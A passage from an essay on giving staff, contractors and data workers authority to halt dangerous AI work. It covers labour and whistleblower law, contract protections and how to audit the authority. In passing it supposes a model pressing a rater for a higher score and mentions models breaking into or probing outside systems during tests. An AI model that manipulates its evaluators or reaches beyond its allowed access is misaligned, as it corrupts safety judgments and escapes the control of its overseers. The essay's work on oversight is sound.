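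Most of these workers see only a fragment of the project. For *Inside the AI Factory* (2023), the journalist Josh Dzieza spoke to more than two dozen annotators around the world. Many didn't know which company they were working for, because projects had code names and the contractors warned them not to discuss their jobs. A worker who noticed a dangerous answer could report it to a supervisor at the contractor, but might not know whether the report ever reached the developer.

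They also have little protection if they complain. In 2025 WIRED reported that GlobalLogic had dismissed more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI, during a dispute over pay and conditions. Two of them filed complaints with the US labour board alleging that they had lost their jobs for speaking up, one about pay and the other on behalf of himself and his colleagues. Google said the workers were employed by GlobalLogic or its subcontractors. These complaints concerned working conditions, so they don't prove that anyone lost a job for reporting a dangerous model. But workers who have watched colleagues leave after complaining would probably expect the same to happen to them if they reported one.

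Platform workers can lose their work without anyone speaking to them. When Remotasks, a platform run by Scale AI, closed in Kenya in March 2024, people who depended on it for their income lost access at very short notice. Mophat Okinyi, a former data worker in Kenya, studied the closure for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project in which workers investigate their own workplaces. A worker on such a platform who stopped receiving tasks after raising a concern might never learn whether the two were connected.

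One danger that can justify stopping this work is harm to the worker. In 2021 and early 2022, Kenyan employees of Sama, a contractor, labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could build a filter. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME in 2023 that they took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, and that some said the work had left them with lasting distress. A right to refuse fits this case well, because declining a passage protects the worker who would have had to read it.

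Workers have to be able to afford to refuse, though. Sama ended its contract with OpenAI eight months early, after OpenAI had also asked for disturbing images, some of them illegal under US law. Its staff no longer had to handle the material, but some moved to lower-paid work and others lost their jobs. A company that wants workers to use a right to refuse should offer them another task at the same rate of pay.

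The other danger comes from the model itself, and refusing a task does little to reduce it. Suppose a rater finds that a new version gives accurate instructions for making a poison, or keeps trying to persuade her to give it a higher score. If she skips the task, it goes to the next rater, and the developer may not learn what she found.

A safety policy should let raters decline to judge answers they don't understand, but Google's instructions once did almost the opposite. According to TechCrunch, GlobalLogic's raters could at first skip questions beyond their expertise. In late 2024, new guidance told them instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note. They could still skip some harmful material, which gave them some protection from disturbing content, but they had lost a simple way to avoid giving an unreliable verdict on, say, a medical answer. The note is a good idea if somebody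 reads it. Otherwise, the developer could treat a guess as evidence that the model is safe.

### Who should be able to stop what

An outsider's authority to stop work should depend far more on what they can see and control than on who pays them. The table sets out a workable way to divide that authority.

| Group | Their own task | A test they are running | Other work at the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
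| Contract engineers inside the developer | May refuse | May stop it | May call a hold, like an employee |
| Testing firms' staff | May refuse | May stop it without asking the client | Guaranteed route |
| Outside red-teamers | May refuse | May stop it, including any agent they have started | Guaranteed route |
| Embedded evaluators | May refuse | May stop it | Guaranteed route, with a required hold for agreed events |
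| Data workers | May refuse without losing pay | Rarely applies | Guaranteed route |

The *guaranteed route* is a way to reach a named person at the developer who can order a hold. The contractor can receive a copy of the message but can't block or delay it. For a testing firm or an evaluator, the route could be the point of contact's phone number. For data workers, it could be a button, shown beside every task, that sends the model's answer and a short comment to the developer's safety team. The button should work even if the worker doesn't know which developer will read the message.

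An accountant on staff could call a hold, while a data worker who has read thousands of the model's answers could only send a warning. This may seem unfair, but part of the reason is how many data workers there can be. If a developer used 10,000 of them and each had the same 0.1% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe release, it could expect ten false calls from them in addition to the four it already expects from employees. Data workers also see individual answers without knowing whether the company has fixed the fault in a later version, so one person with access to the current model could often settle the matter quickly.

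The company still needs a deadline for reviewing warnings. Someone on duty could sort urgent messages within an hour and call a hold if they can't rule out a serious danger. Everyone who sends a warning should get an answer, even if secrecy limits it to "we had already fixed this" or "we have paused the work". If several data workers independently report the same fault, the company should treat their messages as a call for a hold.

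Developers would have to write all this into their contracts with suppliers and require the suppliers to pass the terms on to any subcontractor. A promise in the developer's staff handbook would not help a rater in Nairobi who has never heard the developer's name.

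## Protecting people who stop work, and checking that the authority is used

Before an engineer halts a colleague's test, she may want to know whether the developer could fire her for it. US law protects some workers who refuse a dangerous task and some who report a danger, but it gives very little protection to someone who stops other people's work because that work may harm the public.

### When US law protects a refusal

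The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). At a Whirlpool factory in Marion, Ohio, conveyors carried appliance parts overhead, and a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor caught any that fell. Maintenance workers sometimes stepped onto the screen to clear it. Several had fallen partly through, and one had dropped to the floor and survived. On 28 June 1974 another fell through and died.

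Two of his colleagues, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, complained to the maintenance superintendent and then to the plant's safety director. They asked the director how to reach the local office of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces federal workplace safety law. He told them, but warned that they "had better stop and think" about what they were doing. The next night their foreman ordered them onto an old section of the screen. They refused, so the company sent them home without pay for the last six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

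The court unanimously upheld the regulation that protected them, 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2). Garrahan (2016), in *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, lists five conditions that a worker must meet:

1. She reasonably fears death or serious injury.
2. She refuses in good faith.
3. She has no reasonable alternative, such as a different task or a safer way to do the same one.
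4. There is too little time to remove the danger through the regulator.
5. Where possible, she has asked her employer to correct the danger, and the employer has not done so.

Garrahan ran OSHA's whistleblower programme and wrote the memo because the agency's own staff kept misapplying the test. Investigators had rejected a complaint from a labourer whose employer fired him about ten minutes after he refused to drive a forklift, which he said he had never learned to use. They faulted him for not calling OSHA, without first asking whether he'd had time. In fiscal year 2014 the agency closed 165 complaints because it considered the refusal unprotected, and some of those decisions may have been wrong too.

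Even when read correctly, the rule gives a worker very limited power. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that she cannot order her employer to fix the danger or clear other people out of the area. If a court later decides that she acted unreasonably, the employer may discipline or dismiss her. The justices also left open whether Whirlpool owed the two men their six hours' pay.

When Congress wrote the underlying law in 1970, it rejected a proposal to let federal labour officials temporarily shut down all or part of a plant without going to court. A developer that adopted stop-work authority would therefore give its junior engineers a power over its own work that Congress refused to give those officials.

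An engineer at a desk would usually fail the first of the five conditions, but a few US laws protect workers who refuse tasks that endanger the public. According to OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks*, truck drivers may refuse to drive a vehicle they reasonably fear could seriously injure other people, and sailors have a similar right. Railway workers may also refuse to authorise the use of equipment or track that presents an imminent danger. This is closer to stop-work authority, because a worker who withholds approval can stop others from running trains on a damaged line. A similar law could protect an AI engineer who refuses to approve a test, but none of the laws OSHA describes there is about AI.

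California law offers AI staff a partial substitute. CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice from a California university, explains that the state's general whistleblower law bars employers from punishing employees who refuse to take part in activity that would break state or federal law. Large frontier developers are now legally required to follow their own published safety frameworks, so an engineer could argue that the whistleblower law protects her if she refuses to help release a model that has missed a test the framework requires. She would probably have to show that the release would actually break the law.

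### The AI whistleblower laws

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, protects employees who report dangers. The relevant section, the California Legislature's *California § 1107.1* (2025), doesn't mention stopping work, but it bars a frontier developer from punishing a *covered employee* who discloses either that the developer's work poses a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the state's AI transparency law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe this, and may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

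SB 53 defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from a legal research institute, says this could include anyone who works on information security, since they help prevent model theft. It could also mean only a few members of the safety team, and a court may have to decide. A project manager who noticed a skipped test might have no protection under this clause, although California's older law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law.

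Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections before the bill passed, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). LawAI says outside evaluators are also unprotected, though a contractor who works full-time for one developer might persuade a court that she is an employee.

The threshold for a catastrophic risk is also very high. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and it must involve one of a few listed dangers, such as help with a biological weapon. The break-ins during Irregular's tests probably fell far below that threshold, but any sensible stop-work policy would have covered them.

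The law helps employees more once a case reaches court. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. A judge can order the developer to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and can award her legal fees if she wins. The state penalty is $10,000 per violation. LawAI considers that far too little to deter a large frontier developer, which by definition has revenue above $500 million, but thinks the threat of a lawsuit might.

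A developer can use this law to give some callers legal protection. It could choose a point of contact and reviewers who are covered employees and give them formal authority to investigate and correct dangers. When another covered employee phones them to explain a hold, she is then also making a legally protected report, provided the danger is serious enough. The developer could still argue that it fired her for disrupting the run rather than for the report, but it would have to prove this to the demanding standard above. Garrahan similarly points out that even if the law doesn't protect a refusal, it may protect the complaint that came before it.

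By contrast, the amendments to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act removed a section protecting employees, contractors and subcontractors, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act will therefore not protect people who report concerns or stop work. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

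Workers in New York can still use the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law. It protects employees and many independent contractors who report, object to or refuse to take part in an activity that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An engineer who refuses to run a dangerous test may therefore be better off in New York than in California, despite the gap in the RAISE Act. She would not have a legal right to stop her colleagues in either state.

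Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Under the Act's original timetable, that protection began on 2 August 2026. The directive covers self-employed contractors, suppliers' staff and former employees. It also covers relatives who might suffer retaliation over a report, which LawAI considers important in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. But each member state applies the directive through its own law, so an engineer in California might struggle to rely on it even if Europeans use her company's model. The directive protects people who report breaches but doesn't give them a right to halt work.

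The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. As introduced, it would protect employees and independent contractors who report AI security flaws, breaches of federal law or a developer's failure to deal with a serious public danger. It would not protect them for stopping work. The bill had not become law by the end of 2025, and a drafter should check its current status. Perez wrote in October 2026 that Congress had enacted no system for halting AI, and that state AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose risks but give no one the power to interrupt a running system.

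### The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements

Because the law offers so little help, a caller's main protection is her contract, and staff at AI developers have reason to read theirs closely. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Anyone who broke the agreement could reportedly lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which might be worth far more than their salary. Altman said on 18 May that he was "embarrassed" that this could happen and that the company would change the agreement.

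On 4 June, current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". According to TechRepublic, they asked developers to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism and to end retaliation. They also asked for an anonymous way to take concerns to the company, regulators or independent organisations, and for a culture of open criticism that still protected trade secrets. All the current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. None of the letter's demands would have let employees halt work.

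Some of this has since changed. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company. In October 2024 Anthropic's safety policy ruled out agreements that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. California then banned frontier developers from using contracts or policies to prevent covered employees from making protected reports.

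Juliette Powell, a New York University professor who has studied employee protests, told TechRepublic in 2024 that large technology companies were very unlikely to agree to the letter's terms and enforce them. She was too pessimistic about whether they would agree, since developers did give up some of the agreements. It is harder to know whether they will keep their promises when a dispute is expensive, and the dismissals of three OpenAI safety staff in 2026 left some of their colleagues unsure.

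### What a developer can promise by contract

A developer could put the following terms in every employee's contract:

1. The company will not dismiss, demote, sideline or otherwise penalise anyone for calling a hold in the honest belief that work was dangerous, even if they were wrong.
2. If the company dismisses someone within two years of a call, their unvested shares keep vesting until a reviewer has examined the dismissal. If the call contributed to it, all the shares vest at once.
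3. No secrecy agreement prevents anyone from calling a hold, or from showing the evidence to the point of contact, the reviewers or a regulator.
4. Someone outside the caller's line of management, with no stake in the stopped project, decides any dispute about these terms.

**The standard of belief.** The first term deliberately requires an "honest" belief, which is a weaker standard than a "reasonable" one. Under the *Whirlpool* rule, a worker could lose her job if a judge later disagrees with her, which does little to encourage her to stop work early over a confusing log entry. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a similar change for whistleblowers at a government AI project, who would need only a reasonable belief that speaking up would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. A company could still discipline someone who invented a danger, but it should have to prove the dishonesty.

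The 2024 dispute was about vested shares, but a current employee may have more to lose in unvested shares. Suppose an engineer receives $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. If the company fires her after one year, she loses $3 million, or 300 times California's maximum penalty for the retaliation. The contract should also let her sell vested shares on the same terms as everyone else. Shares in a private company are hard to sell except when the company arranges a sale, so excluding her from one could punish her severely even if she keeps her shares.

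Someone who expects to lose their job could abuse this term by calling a hold to protect their shares. The reviewer can deal with most such cases by checking whether the company had recorded the performance problem before the hold. A few undeserving people might still keep their shares for some extra months, but that would harm the company much less than a danger nobody dared to mention.

**Secrecy.** An engineer can't consult a lawyer about her confidentiality agreements while a model is probing an outside network, so the third term makes an exception to them in advance. The exception doesn't let her post a model's training details online. The company should repeat it in each confidentiality agreement so that a later agreement doesn't appear to override it.

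An employee who stops work can't be wholly anonymous, because the reviewers need to ask her what she saw. The point of contact can still withhold her name from her managers during the review. If she later alleges retaliation, an independent director or an outside arbitrator should decide the claim, since her department head may be the person she is accusing.

A promise that appears only in the employee handbook may be worthless in court, because many US employers state that their handbook is not a contract. The employee would also have to enforce the promise herself. According to OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*, the agency cannot enforce union contracts that give workers a right to refuse, and it presumably could not enforce an AI developer's contract either. The company could make the promise more credible by paying the employee's reasonable legal costs and accepting the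 same burden of proof as under California's law. It should also promise, in its contracts with suppliers, not to ask an agency to replace someone because she called a hold.

### How offshore operators audit the authority

The offshore rules are a disappointing guide to checking whether anyone would use stop-work authority. The eCFR text requires an audit every three years to cover the authority but doesn't specify how to test it. An auditor could find all the required records of training and restarts in order on a platform where no one had ever dared to stop work. The industry standards that the regulation adopts may lead auditors to do more, such as interviewing crews.

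Some of the surrounding arrangements are worth copying. The operator's own staff may join the independent auditor's team but cannot lead it. BSEE, the offshore regulator, receives the audit plan at least 30 days in advance and can change the list of facilities, so an operator cannot limit the audit to its best platform. BSEE may also make random visits and ask the operator to demonstrate its procedures. After the audit, the operator has 60 days to send BSEE the findings and a plan that names the people responsible for correcting each fault.

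Offshore operators must also run realistic emergency drills and then analyse what went wrong. But the rules don't specifically require drills in which a worker has to decide whether to stop a job, the kind an AI developer would most need.

No regulator would oversee such an audit at an AI developer. Embedded evaluators could do it if their agreements covered it, or the board could hire another outside firm. The auditor should report to the board, which could read the results alongside the quarterly summary of anonymous reports that California already requires.

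### What an auditor should measure

The auditor could begin with six measures:

| Measure | What to compare | What a bad result might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Calls by rank and team | Calls per 100 people, including contractors | Junior staff are afraid, or a team with risky work has stopped noticing danger |
| Time to hold | The time of the caller's first message and the time the machines stopped | Callers wait for permission, or nobody answers at night |
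| Share of calls upheld | The reviewers' decisions and the auditor's own verdict on the same evidence | Reviewers dismiss real dangers |
| Restarts | Who approved each one, the evidence they had, and whether the problem returned | Managers restart their own projects, or accept untested repairs |
| Callers' careers a year later | Pay, promotions, projects and departures among callers and similar colleagues | Calling a hold damages a career |
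| Unannounced drills | Planted warnings and the calls that followed | People miss the signs, or see them and wait |

There is no correct share of calls to uphold. On the assumptions used earlier, only about one call in 39 would concern a real danger, so a low share could be healthy. If I were a director, I would worry more about a share near 100%, because it would suggest that people call only when they are already certain. The auditor should judge a sample of closed cases without seeing the reviewers' decisions, then compare the verdicts.

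Retaliation is hard to detect when few people have called a hold. Suppose 20 people called one last year, and 10% of similar employees leave in a typical year. An auditor would expect two of the callers to have left. Chance alone would produce four or more departures about one time in eight, and six or more about one time in 90. Some callers might have resigned in frustration without any retaliation, so the auditor should also interview those who left. The auditor should come from outside the company and hold the list of names, because the check could otherwise expose callers to their managers.

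Drills can test the authority without waiting for a real danger. In a simple drill of the stopping procedure, someone phones the point of contact at three in the morning and asks for a hold on a spare training job, and the auditor times how long the job takes to stop. In a more demanding drill, which tests people, the auditor plants a sign of trouble in a disposable test, such as a log entry that appears to show a connection to an outside system, and sees whether anyone calls.

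Frequent drills could teach staff to dismiss real alerts as exercises. OpenAI's responders may have made a similar mistake in June 2026, when they traced suspicious scanning to a cyber test and let it continue. Staff should treat every warning as real until the point of contact confirms that it is a drill. The company should also promise not to discipline anyone who misses a planted sign, because the drills are meant to test the system.

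### A year without a call

Suppose the 4,000-person developer lets everyone call a four-hour hold, and nobody does so for a year. Even if there was nothing dangerous to stop, as its chief executive might tell the board, that wouldn't explain why nobody called a hold by mistake.

With 50 runs, tests and releases a year and an average of four false calls for each, as assumed earlier, the company should expect about 200 false calls a year. If that estimate is ten times too high, it should still expect 20, and the chance of having none would be about two in a billion if people make these mistakes independently. If the estimate is a hundred times too high, the company should expect two, and the chance of having none would be about 14%. A year with no calls is therefore a reason to suspect that staff aren't using the authority.

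Several explanations are possible, and the auditor needs different checks to separate them:

| Explanation | Check | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing needed stopping | Search monitoring records for events that should have led to a hold | There were none, and staff do call in drills |
| Staff stopped work informally | Look at jobs that ended early and ask why | Engineers ended some over safety worries but logged no call |
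| Staff don't know how to call | Ask a random sample what they would do about an alarming log entry | Many can't name the point of contact or find the number |
| Too few people saw the evidence | Trace who received each serious alert, and when | The alerts reached a handful of people, or arrived after the work had finished |
| People saw danger and kept quiet | Hold confidential interviews and run drills | They noticed the signs but feared trouble or deferred to a colleague |
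| Managers diverted the calls | Compare messages to managers with the official log | Staff asked for a stop, and a manager told them to wait |

The auditor should search the monitoring records first, because doing so need not alert anyone. Suppose the search finds six events that met the company's own criteria for a hold. That would rule out the chief executive's explanation. In two of the events, an engineer quietly ended the job herself. In the other four, the work continued even though the alerts had reached about 30 people.

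The auditor then questions 60 randomly chosen employees, and 51 know how to call a hold, so ignorance is probably not the main problem. Next, the auditor runs ten drills, each with a planted warning. Somebody messages a manager in seven of them, but nobody contacts the point of contact in any of the ten. Ten drills are too few for a precise estimate, but if staff called a hold over one warning in four, ten drills would pass without a hold only about 6% of the time.

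These results suggest that staff notice danger but leave the decision to their manager, much as the operator at Toledo asked over the radio for somebody to make a call. More training on the authority would probably achieve little, since most staff already know what it allows. The company could instead require any manager who receives a message about danger to pass it to the point of contact within five minutes, and treat it as a call from the person who sent it. It should not set a target for the number of calls, because staff could meet it with trivial ones. Six months later, the auditor can plant ten more warnings and count how many lead to a hold.
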